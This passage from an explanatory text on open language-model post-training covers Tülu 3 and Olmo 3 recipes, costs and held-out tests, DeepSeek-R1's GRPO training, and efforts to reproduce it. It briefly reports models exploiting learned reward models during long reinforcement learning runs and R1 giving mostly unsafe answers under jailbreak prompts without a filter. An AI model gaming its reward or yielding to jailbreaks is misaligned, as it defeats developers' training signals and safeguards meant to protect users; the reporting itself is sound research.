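The average rose at each step, but most of the gain came from a single test each time. AlpacaEval 2, a newer version of the chat benchmark used for Zephyr, accounts for about four-fifths of DPO's improvement in the nine-test average. The benchmark's judge is from the same GPT-4 family as the model that labeled the preference pairs. MATH accounts for about four-fifths of RLVR's improvement, as expected, since every training problem came from the MATH training set.

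The stages also had different effects at different model sizes. DPO raised the MATH score by 10.5 points at 8 billion parameters and by 8.6 at 70 billion, but lowered it by 3.5 at 405 billion. RLVR raised it by 0.7 points at 70 billion and by 7.4 at 405 billion. The largest model's RLVR data was different, so size may not be the whole explanation. Even so, a developer could not have relied on tests with a small model to predict what each stage would do to a large one.

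### Tests that the developers did not look at

Even with leaked questions removed, a recipe gradually adapts to MATH if a team dozens of times keeps whichever mixture gets the best MATH score. Ai2 therefore divided its tests into a development set, which guided decisions, and a held-out set, whose scores the team did not look at until the models were finished. Most skills had one test in each set. For instruction following, the researchers wrote a new test with 52 constraints that IFEval does not include, such as ending every sentence with an emoji.

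The held-out tests showed some overfitting. Between SFT and the final version, the 70-billion-parameter model's MATH score rose from 53.7 to 63.0, but its score on DeepMind Mathematics, the held-out counterpart, only went from 49.7 to 49.8. Lambert and colleagues suspect that formatting was the main cause. The models had learned to write in LaTeX, the typesetting language that MATH requires, and used it even where it interfered with their reasoning and the automatic grading. On instruction following, the same model scored 83.2 on IFEval and 27.8 on the new constraints. Meta's model dropped from 88.0 to 34.5, so this weakness was not specific to Tülu 3.

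The ranking against Meta's post-training also reversed on the held-out tests. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 averaged 76.2 on the development tests, compared with 74.1 for Llama 3.1 Instruct, but 47.2 on the held-out tests, compared with Llama's 51.3. The 8-billion-parameter models showed the same reversal. Meta may have used some of the held-out tests while developing Llama, which would make the comparison unfair to Tülu 3. However, Tülu 3's lead on the development tests came partly from safety, for which there was no held-out test. The Tülu 3 team concluded that its recipe generalizes well, and the held-out average did rise from 41.0 after SFT to 44.4 in the final 70-billion-parameter model. The evidence that the recipe surpassed Meta's post-training is much weaker.

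### Building Olmo 3's base model

Tülu 3 was open only from SFT onward, because Meta has not released Llama's pretraining data. But Ai2 also had its own base models, and it released OLMo 2 in December 2024, a month after Tülu 3. When asked on the Interconnects podcast how the team had moved so quickly from Tülu 3 to OLMo 2, Lambert said they "just applied the recipe."

Olmo 3 followed in November 2025 in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ettinger and colleagues released what they call the whole model flow, which includes the checkpoints, data, code and training logs from every stage. They also published the 9-trillion-token pool they selected the pretraining data from, along with a 150-billion-token sample for people with less computing power. The published training mixtures are reconstructions that contain all the tokens the models were trained on.

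For pretraining, the team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, foreign languages and poor text reduced these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. To decide how much of each topic to include, the researchers trained many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters, on different mixtures. They fitted an equation that predicted test results from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted results. The final data repeats the best web pages up to seven times and omits the worst. It has 5.9 trillion tokens, about three-quarters of them from web pages and most of the rest from academic PDFs and code. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of it, and the larger one stopped at 5.5 trillion.

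Midtraining used another 100 billion tokens. To test a candidate dataset with little compute, the team trained a model on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared it with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. The team then used promising datasets in full-length trials, and fine-tuned some of the resulting models to check that the gains remained after SFT.

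In one experiment, Ai2 included a chat template in the midtraining data, with special tokens marking the turns in a conversation. The base model's GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to zero because it had started printing those tokens in its answers, and the grading program could no longer find the result. Writing the same template in ordinary text gave a score of 46.0. Ai2 therefore left the special tokens for SFT, and anyone who builds on its base models can avoid the same problem.

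The researchers also trained one model on the original data and another on the same data with leaked test questions removed. Some scores were lower without the leaks, including the one on DROP, a reading test on which InstructGPT had also done poorly. On GSM8K, however, the model trained on the cleaned data scored higher, even though the original data had contained the whole test. The developers of Marin, a fully open model from Stanford, had already reported the same surprising result. They thought that the leaked questions were in a different format from the test, so memorizing them did not help. Both groups could check this in their own models because they knew exactly what was in the training data.

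The last stage of base training extended the context from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, with 50 billion more tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger. About a third of this data consisted of long documents, and the rest was short text that helped preserve earlier skills. In an early trial with the proportions reversed, scores on ordinary tests fell by 2.5 points instead of 0.8. The 32-billion-parameter model changed as follows:

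| After | Math | Code | Answering questions in its own words | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 48.4 | 29.8 | 76.1 | 71.7 |
| Midtraining | 69.7 | 39.7 | 79.4 | 76.9 |
| Long-context extension | 61.4 | 39.7 | 79.7 | 76.2 |

A large share of Olmo 3's final ability in math and code comes from midtraining on 100 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of the number used in pretraining. Extending the context then lowered math scores by eight points, a drop similar to the one AMD saw with Instella-MoE.

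### The Think and Instruct models

Ai2 trained two main kinds of assistant from the base model. Olmo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before it answers. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, can call outside tools, and was trained on preference data that favors short answers. A third branch, RL-Zero, skips SFT so researchers can study reinforcement learning on a base model whose training data is known.

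Both assistants follow Tülu 3's order of SFT, DPO and RLVR, but use GRPO-style reinforcement learning instead of PPO. The preference pairs now come from a larger and a smaller model of the same family, as they do for Instella-MoE. Ettinger and colleagues report that Think improved at all three stages, and that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after SFT. This is some evidence for keeping DPO, at least when the SFT data comes from other models, although most leading developers have dropped it.

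These are the final scores of the flagship model, Olmo 3.1 Think, alongside those of its predecessor and of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3, all with 32 billion parameters:

| Test | OLMo 2 Instruct | Olmo 3.1 Think | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 49.2 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.9 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10.6 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 36.4 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
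| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.4 | 57.5 | 67.3 |
| PopQA (facts about lesser-known subjects) | 37.2 | 30.9 | 30.7 |

Olmo 3.1 Think was trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen3. It came close to Qwen3 or beat it in math and instruction following, but was well behind in science and programming. It was also worse than OLMo 2 at recalling obscure facts. The base model has a milder form of the same tradeoff, which its developers attribute to the emphasis on science, math and code in the training data.

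### What a full run costs

Training and evaluating the first 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors. Ai2 puts the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per processor-hour. More than 90 percent of the computing went into the base model, but post-training took longer than its final runs because the team repeated each stage with different settings.

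For SFT, Ai2 tried four learning rates side by side, each on 256 processors for 36 hours, then spent half a day testing and merging the results. A similar search for DPO needed about 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, including at least one lost to similar problems. After the first release, Ai2 continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 processors to make Olmo 3.1 Think. At the same price, that would add about $226,000.

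The $2.75 million is the cost of applying a finished recipe. It excludes salaries and the work of developing the recipe, which the team did on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Someone who copies Olmo 3 can avoid much of the research but still needs the cluster.

Post-training someone else's base model is far cheaper. The final runs for the smallest Tülu 3 model took 192 processor-hours for SFT, 80 for DPO and 520 for reinforcement learning. At Ai2's later price per processor-hour, these runs would cost about $1,600 in total.

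### Following an open recipe elsewhere

Such figures make post-training feasible for a single researcher. In *From Base to Reasoning Model*, Siri took Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model through midtraining, SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning in weeks, on one machine with eight A100 processors. The project drew on Olmo 3's sequence of stages but relied mainly on the recipe and datasets of Hugging Face's SmolLM3.

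The model's GSM8K score rose from about 2 percent to 34 after midtraining. SFT and preference tuning brought it only to 37, and reinforcement learning on math problems then raised it to 72. The score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, was 15 percent after midtraining and roughly tripled with SFT. After preference tuning, it reached 61 percent when the model answered without reasoning first, compared with 47 for Meta's own instruction-tuned version. Scores on science questions showed almost no lasting improvement, starting at 23 percent and ending at 27.

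Preference tuning needs a second copy of the model, and the machine had limited memory, so Siri had to cut the maximum length of an example from about 24,000 tokens to 8,192 and discard everything longer. This removed the examples that taught long reasoning. The remaining data favored short answers that followed instructions closely, which may explain why instruction following improved at this stage while science scores fell when the model reasoned before answering.

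It is hard to say how close this came to the original, because Siri compared the model with Meta's and not with SmolLM3, which has three times as many parameters. As in Tülu 3, instruction following improved mostly in SFT and preference tuning, and math improved sharply when reinforcement learning rewarded it. This loosely supports the second sense of reproducibility, that a similar recipe gives similar behavior, but the evidence comes from one project with a single sequence of checkpoints up to the reinforcement learning stage.

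Ai2 also had to reproduce two public datasets, one of rewritten math and one of rewritten Python code, with mixed results. Both had worked well in trials, but their makers had used Llama models for the rewriting, and the resulting license terms kept Ai2 from using them. The team therefore followed the published methods to make its own versions, rewriting the math with Qwen3. In a short trial, its math version raised MATH scores by 18.5 points, against 16.0 for the original, though it was also a larger dataset. Its code version raised HumanEval scores by only 5.0 points, against 10.3 for the original, and needed two and a half times as much data to beat it.

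### Marin and Apertus

Ai2 is not the only group that publishes its whole process. Besides Stanford's Marin, there is the first version of the Swiss model Apertus. Ettinger and colleagues tested the base models of all three projects:

| Base model | Math | Code | Answering questions in its own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 61.9 | 39.7 | 79.8 |
| Marin 32B | 49.3 | 30.8 | 80.3 |
| Apertus 70B | 39.7 | 23.3 | 75.0 |

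Olmo 3's lead probably comes from the choice of data, particularly in midtraining. Model size and quantity of text don't explain it, because Apertus has more than twice as many parameters as Olmo 3 and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Ai2 designed this set of tests to guide its own decisions, which gives Olmo 3 an advantage. But the three models ranked in the same order on four tests that Ai2 had held back until the end. The gap between Olmo 3 and Marin was smaller on those tests, at 1.6 points on a harder version of MMLU and 2.9 on DeepMind Mathematics.

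### Where the openness ends

Most of Olmo 3's SFT data consists of Qwen and DeepSeek outputs, and its midtraining data includes reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Anyone can read this text and train on it. A researcher who finds an odd habit in Olmo 3 can search the data for its source, which is impossible with Qwen3. But if the habit came from a Qwen answer, the researcher can't trace it further, because Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data.

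Fresh data is also hard to make in the same way once a teacher model becomes unavailable. When Ai2 updated UltraFeedback's method for Tülu 3, it had to replace some of the models that had written the original answers because they were no longer accessible.

Lambert remarked on Interconnects that even a fully detailed recipe is hard to modify and study, and that he could not give another team useful advice without spending many hours a week on the details of its training. He had recently left Ai2, and Timbers was about to leave, so Ai2 was losing some of what they knew about Olmo 3.

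They also doubt that Olmo 3 represents what the leading laboratories do. Lambert thinks Tülu 3 was fairly close to commercial practice when it came out, and Timbers points out that DeepSeek published a very similar recipe a month later, using more compute. Leading developers have since moved to pipelines with many more parts, which different teams can build in parallel. Ai2 kept three stages partly because it was too small to organize anything more complicated. Lambert thinks even three stages strained the institute and helped make Olmo 3 late as a reasoning model.

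In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which changed how most developers train models for reasoning. Ai2 chose to add reasoning to its existing recipe instead of reproducing R1's. Lambert calls this easier but thinks it leaves less room for improvement with more computing. However, he is not sure that R1's approach would have been useful for models as small as Olmo 3.

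## DeepSeek-R1 and the attempts to reproduce it

The largest Tülu 3 model finished its training with 75 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it had trained with 10,400 such steps and no SFT. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero and the more polished R1, which DeepSeek built with R1-Zero's help. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. OpenAI had published little about how it trained o1, but DeepSeek released R1's weights and explained its method. Other groups began trying to reproduce the method within days.

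### R1-Zero

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. The training prompt required the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, but did not specify how to reason. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against test cases. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for keeping to the format. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them. It also avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen models exploit them in long runs.

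At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 over the run. The final score was 86.7 when the model answered each problem many times and only its most common answer was graded. The answers grew steadily longer, although the model was not rewarded for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

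DeepSeek's team called one such passage an "aha moment", which became the best-known part of the paper. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training and became much more frequent after step 8,000. At step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and score then jumped, so this change may explain some of the apparent leap. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team toned down its descriptions of the model as human-like after comments from Nature's reviewers.

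The base model's training data probably also included a good deal of worked reasoning. DeepSeek trained it on web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic text, but found that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether RL depends on such data, the team applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Long reasoning can apparently develop without examples from o1, at least in a model that already specializes in mathematics.

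### How GRPO scores an answer

Tülu 3 used PPO, whose value model has to judge unfinished answers. That is hard for long reasoning, because the model may later reverse what it has just written. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drops the value model and compares each answer with the others to the same question. If the model writes $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

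$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average of the $G$ rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

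Training then maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \Big( \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_i \Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{P_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

where $P_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the answers and $D_i$ estimates the KL divergence from a reference model. The objective makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, and the clip limits each update as in PPO. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's value, and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The model could therefore move much further from its starting point than InstructGPT could.

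DeepSeek also set the clipping parameter $\varepsilon$ unusually high, using 10 in R1's first stage of RL where PPO normally uses about 0.2. Taken literally, this lets the probability of a right answer rise elevenfold before clipping takes effect, and doesn't limit how far the probability of a wrong answer can fall. The team reported that a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one can make training unstable.

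Dropping the value model mainly saves memory and tuning. DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on a 16-billion-parameter model and found PPO much worse when λ, which sets how much weight PPO gives the value model's intermediate estimates over the final result, was 0.95, the default in most open-source code. With λ at 1.0, PPO came close to GRPO. Someone who had tried PPO only with the default could easily have blamed the algorithm rather than the setting.

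### Two biases and how later versions changed them

The formula above treats each answer as a unit. In the version that DeepSeek first published in 2024, and that many libraries copied, the loss is averaged over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 contributes −0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 if it has 1,000, so training does less to discourage rambling when the model is wrong. Among right answers, the tokens of shorter ones are reinforced more strongly. The gradient accumulation error also involved an average of averages, but here it was part of the published method.

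Dividing by the standard deviation introduces a second bias by giving extra weight to questions that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. If four of eight answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the absolute advantages add up to 8. If one is right, the standard deviation is 0.33 and they add up to 5.3, or 66 percent as much. Without the division, the totals would be 4 and 1.75, so the harder question would have 44 percent as much influence.

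Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed removing both in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). Their version, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, and it divides the token losses by a constant instead of by each answer's length. In the example with two right answers, the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25. Wrong answers no longer grew as long, and accuracy did not fall. This also weakens the idea that longer answers during RL always mean deeper reasoning.

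DAPO, from Qiying Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University (2025), keeps the division by the standard deviation but averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so that every token counts equally. It also raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. Under the usual limit, a token's probability can rise only from 0.01 to 0.012 in one update, which makes it hard for rare tokens to become common. DAPO also discards questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong and draws other questions until the batch is full. Finally, it reduces the reward gradually as an answer approaches the maximum length, because cutting off sound reasoning and marking it wrong gives the model a misleading signal.

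### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages, beginning again from the base model.

The first stage was a "cold start" of SFT on several thousand examples. DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept the correct and readable ones, and had people rewrite some in a conversational style. A language model rewrote the rest in the same style, and people checked the results. The team preferred first-person reasoning because users found it more engaging. They acknowledged that it could lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid style came mainly from the team's own choices.

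The second stage was RL on reasoning problems with an extra reward for language consistency, measured as the share of words in the target language. This reward slightly lowered coding scores but kept the reasoning readable.

In the third stage, the RL-trained model wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. For some problems with no simple check, DeepSeek-V3, the company's existing assistant, compared the solution with a reference answer. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, and the team added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions and other tasks. The team then fine-tuned the base model, not the RL-trained one, on all of this data.

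The last stage combined program-checked rewards with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by DeepSeek-V3. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model learned to exploit them, and its reward kept rising while its score on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. Program-checked rewards thus replaced most of the human-preference rewards that InstructGPT had used for RL.

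| Test | R1-Zero | Cold start | Reasoning RL | SFT on 800,000 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
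| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The cold start made the model better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points, which the later stages had to recover. Making the model pleasant to use also left R1 below R1-Zero on the Chinese math competition and on graduate-level science. The last stage mostly improved chat scores.

DeepSeek reports that the computing took 147,000 processor-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, with about two-thirds of it going to R1-Zero. These figures exclude the base model, salaries and failed experiments. The failed experiments included attempts to reward each step of the reasoning separately and to search through possible solutions as chess programs do.

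### Distillation into smaller models

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on the same 800,000 examples, using only SFT. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9.3 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

To test whether RL alone could match distillation in a small model, the team ran more than 10,000 steps of RL on Qwen2.5-32B. The resulting model scored 47.0 on the AIME, while the same base model scored 72.6 after distillation. Earlier RL attempts on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters had brought no meaningful improvement because the models' answers became repetitive as they grew longer. Copying a strong model's reasoning was clearly the better choice for developers with limited computing power, and it meant that many new reasoning models would learn from the same teacher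 model.

### The safety of the released weights

DeepSeek's online service adds a filter to R1. When a conversation matches a list of keywords, DeepSeek-V3 reviews it and can have the answer withdrawn. People who download the weights don't get this filter. DeepSeek tested the model both ways on 1,120 risky questions, first as written and then combined with jailbreak prompts:

| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | With jailbreaks (%) |
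|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |

V3 and R1 have the same base model, so the gap between them must come from post-training, though the experiment doesn't isolate which part of it. DeepSeek described the unfiltered model as moderately safe overall, which is reasonable for plain questions but much too generous for jailbreaks. The company recommended that others add a similar filter. The tables leave out the distilled models, which had no RL stage to reinforce safe behavior.

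### What DeepSeek kept back

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the distilled models under the permissive MIT license, along with code to run them, but not the training code. In *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, a contributor called the missing data-processing and training code the "secret sauce".

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in Nature in September, gives many of the settings, including the clipping value of 10. Its data statement offers only samples of the data. The longer version says the SFT and RL data will be available at an address given as "xxx", and that the reviewers received the data as an attachment. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who had led the Zephyr project, told Scientific American that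 without a norm of publishing most of this process, it becomes very hard to evaluate whether such systems pose risks.

Some details remain unclear even in the long version. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps of 32 questions amount to 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 questions. The list of reasoning data for RL contains only about 80,000, or 88,000 with the bug-fixing tasks, so R1-Zero presumably used a different set. The third stage is also easy to misread. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says that DeepSeek fine-tuned the model from the first RL stage. According to DeepSeek's appendix, the team went back to the base model and used the RL-trained model only to write training examples. Someone who followed the survey would therefore build a different pipeline, and InstructGPT's simplified diagram could mislead readers in the same way.

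### Rebuilding the distilled models

Hugging Face started Open R1 to build the missing parts of the R1 pipeline. The project plans three steps: reproduce the distilled models, then R1-Zero's pure RL, and finally the whole sequence from base model to finished assistant. It has announced completing only the first, on May 26, 2025.

For that step, the team published its own collections of R1's solutions, beginning with 220,000 in mathematics and then about 100,000 in competitive programming. The final set, Mixture-of-Thoughts, has 350,000 verified solutions in mathematics, code and science. Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* describes a model trained on it from the same Qwen base as DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model:

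| Test | Open-R1's model | DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.4 | 37.4 |

This is a successful reproduction in the second sense, since a similar recipe gave a similar model, but it was not an exact repeat. Open-R1 used less than half as many examples as DeepSeek and made five passes through them instead of two or three.

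The same project found it harder to reproduce DeepSeek's test scores, even with DeepSeek's own weights. On the 2024 AIME, Hugging Face measured 63.0 for the distilled Llama 70B, while DeepSeek had reported 70.0. Hugging Face suggested that the differences came from the number of answers sampled per problem, which DeepSeek had not specified. DeepSeek later reported in its longer paper that it had sampled 64 answers per AIME problem, the same number as Hugging Face, so the gap probably came from something else, such as the prompt or the grading program.

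*OpenThoughts* also published reasoning data. A model trained on its second dataset, which had a million examples, was the first trained on public reasoning data to match DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model on standard benchmarks. The team then ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to choose questions and answers. The resulting 1.2 million examples came from QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, instead of R1. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 53 percent on the 2025 AIME, 15.3 points above DeepSeek's model of the same size.

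The project also reports a GPQA score of 54, a lead of 20.5 points over DeepSeek's model. That implies a score of about 33 for DeepSeek's model, but DeepSeek had measured it at 49.1 and Hugging Face at about 50 to 52. Most of the lead therefore depends on how the team ran the test. The new data still looks better than DeepSeek's, but by less than 20.5 points on GPQA.

### Rebuilding the reinforcement learning

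DAPO is probably the best-known attempt to repeat the RL itself. Its team released the training code, built on the verl library, and about 17,000 mathematics problems. Plain GRPO, starting from Qwen2.5-32B, scored 30 on the 2024 AIME, well below DeepSeek's 47. With all of DAPO's changes, the score rose to 50 in half the steps DeepSeek used. Discarding questions whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong accounted for the last 8 points. Verma remarks that the paper mentions the failure of plain GRPO almost in passing, though this may be the most useful result for someone trying to repeat R1-Zero from its description.

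Open-Reasoner-Zero, from Jingcheng Hu and colleagues (2025), used ordinary PPO with λ set to 1.0 and no KL penalty. It reached a similar score, about 48, with the same base model in roughly a tenth of the steps. The choice between PPO and GRPO evidently mattered less than the settings. Zichen Liu's team reached 43.3 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Dr. GRPO in 27 hours on eight processors.

All three groups matched or came close to the result of DeepSeek's experiment on a smaller model. None repeated R1-Zero at 671 billion parameters, where it scored 77.9. All three started from Qwen2.5 models, as DeepSeek had in its 32-billion-parameter experiment.

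### Rewards that should not have worked

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct reward with worse ones. In one version, a program rewarded answers at random. In another, it rewarded only answers that matched a wrong solution. The gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, were as follows:

| What earned the reward | Gain (points) |
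|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned mathematics from them. The same rewards mostly did not improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

Shao's team traced much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to work through problems by writing Python code, even though it can't run the code. Answers with code were more often correct, and their share rose from 65 percent to more than 90 percent during training, even with meaningless rewards. The team argued that clipping, which limits updates unevenly, favors whatever the model already tends to do, which in Qwen's case happened to help. When they removed the clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

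Mingqi Wu and colleagues offered another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which was that the model had been trained on the test questions. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 question, and it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems published after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen's rate fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's training data, though it does not establish how much of the gain from RL came from memorization.

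To separate the two, Wu's team generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen, while random and wrong rewards did not. RLVR could therefore produce real improvement, but MATH-500 was a poor test of it. Memory and the coding habit could both have contributed to Shao's results, since either would let RL bring out correct answers that the model could already produce.

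This objection applies less to R1 itself. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared any run of ten tokens with a test question, including about six million in mathematics, but acknowledged that this method could miss paraphrases. R1 also solved 75 percent of the 2025 AIME, a competition held after its release.

### Thirty problems and one random seed

Many of the smaller projects claimed progress based on gains of a few points on the AIME. Each year's test has 30 problems across two parts, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models with the same software, using many random seeds to sample answers. On such small benchmarks, scores typically had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across seeds. Prompts, sampling settings and even hardware also affected scores.

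Under these conditions, most of the RL methods improved only slightly on the models they had started from, and the gains were often small enough to be due to chance. Models fine-tuned on reasoning examples held up better. Most of these RL projects had started from DeepSeek's distilled models, which were already strong, so the finding does not show that RL is useless on a base model. The results also show that a table comparing single runs can rank methods in almost any order. Verma describes a similar case in his own work, where a ranking based on 36 test questions changed when he used 500.

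### How one model family made a local effect look general

Researchers chose Qwen because its models were free, came in many sizes and improved quickly under RL, while Llama models of the same size often earned almost no reward at the start. Using the same base model also made papers easier to compare. But when dozens of groups find that a new method improves Qwen2.5-Math, their results are much weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests. If the model has a useful habit that almost any training strengthens, or has memorized part of the test, every group will see the same gain. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds will reproduce that gain, and only another base model or a new test can expose the problem.

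DeepSeek's failures with smaller models were an early sign of this dependence on the base model. A developer who tried the recipe on an unsuitable base model might have concluded that the recipe did not work and never published the result.

Ai2 ran a cleaner test with Olmo 3 RL-Zero, applying RLVR directly to its 7-billion-parameter base model with prompts it had checked for overlap with the test questions. The pretraining and midtraining data are public, so others can repeat that check. Correct rewards improved the model, but random rewards brought no benefit on the mathematics tests. This suggests that the gains from correct rewards did not come simply from leaked answers. The result doesn't explain why random rewards had helped Qwen, because Olmo 3 may lack both the memorized questions and the coding habit. Olmo 3's midtraining also included worked reasoning, so RL-Zero is less of a fresh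 start than its name implies.

### What later work has settled

Work in 2026 supports R1's combination of SFT and RL more than R1-Zero's use of RL alone. Limozin and colleagues found that RL after correct SFT also improved Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics, so the benefit of RLVR is not confined to Qwen. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed applications from 2023 to 2025 and found them converging on pipelines that combine SFT and RL. They also found that developers increasingly generate training data with open-weight models instead of paying for access to closed ones.

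Researchers still disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it improves reliability, after finding that base models given enough attempts could solve at least as many problems as their RL-trained versions. Verma agrees in a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". The distinction matters less to users, who usually want a right answer on the first attempt, than to developers deciding where to spend money. If RL only improves reliability, a reasoning model's limits come mostly from its pretraining and midtraining data, which DeepSeek and Alibaba have not released.

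## The 2026 recipes that merge specialist models

DeepSeek trained R1 as a single model through every stage. By December 2025, according to Lambert and Timbers, it was training six specialists with RL, using their answers as SFT data for a general model, and finishing with one RL run on all subjects together. For V4, released in April 2026, DeepSeek replaced that last run with a stage, described in *DeepSeek-V4*, where the final model writes its own answers and more than ten specialists correct them token by token. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, had published the same idea in January as multi-teacher on-policy distillation, and NVIDIA used it for a large model in June.

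### How one student learns from several teachers

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-stage recipe. SFT produces a general model, and separate RL runs then produce specialists in areas such as search, coding, mathematics and safety. In the last stage, the general model is the student. It answers prompts from every area, and the specialist for each area acts as its teacher. This stage is called "on-policy" because the student trains on text it has written itself, whereas in DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into small models, the students trained on text that R1 had written.

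At each point in an answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token, and training pulls the student's probabilities toward them. The quantity to make small is the reverse KL divergence,

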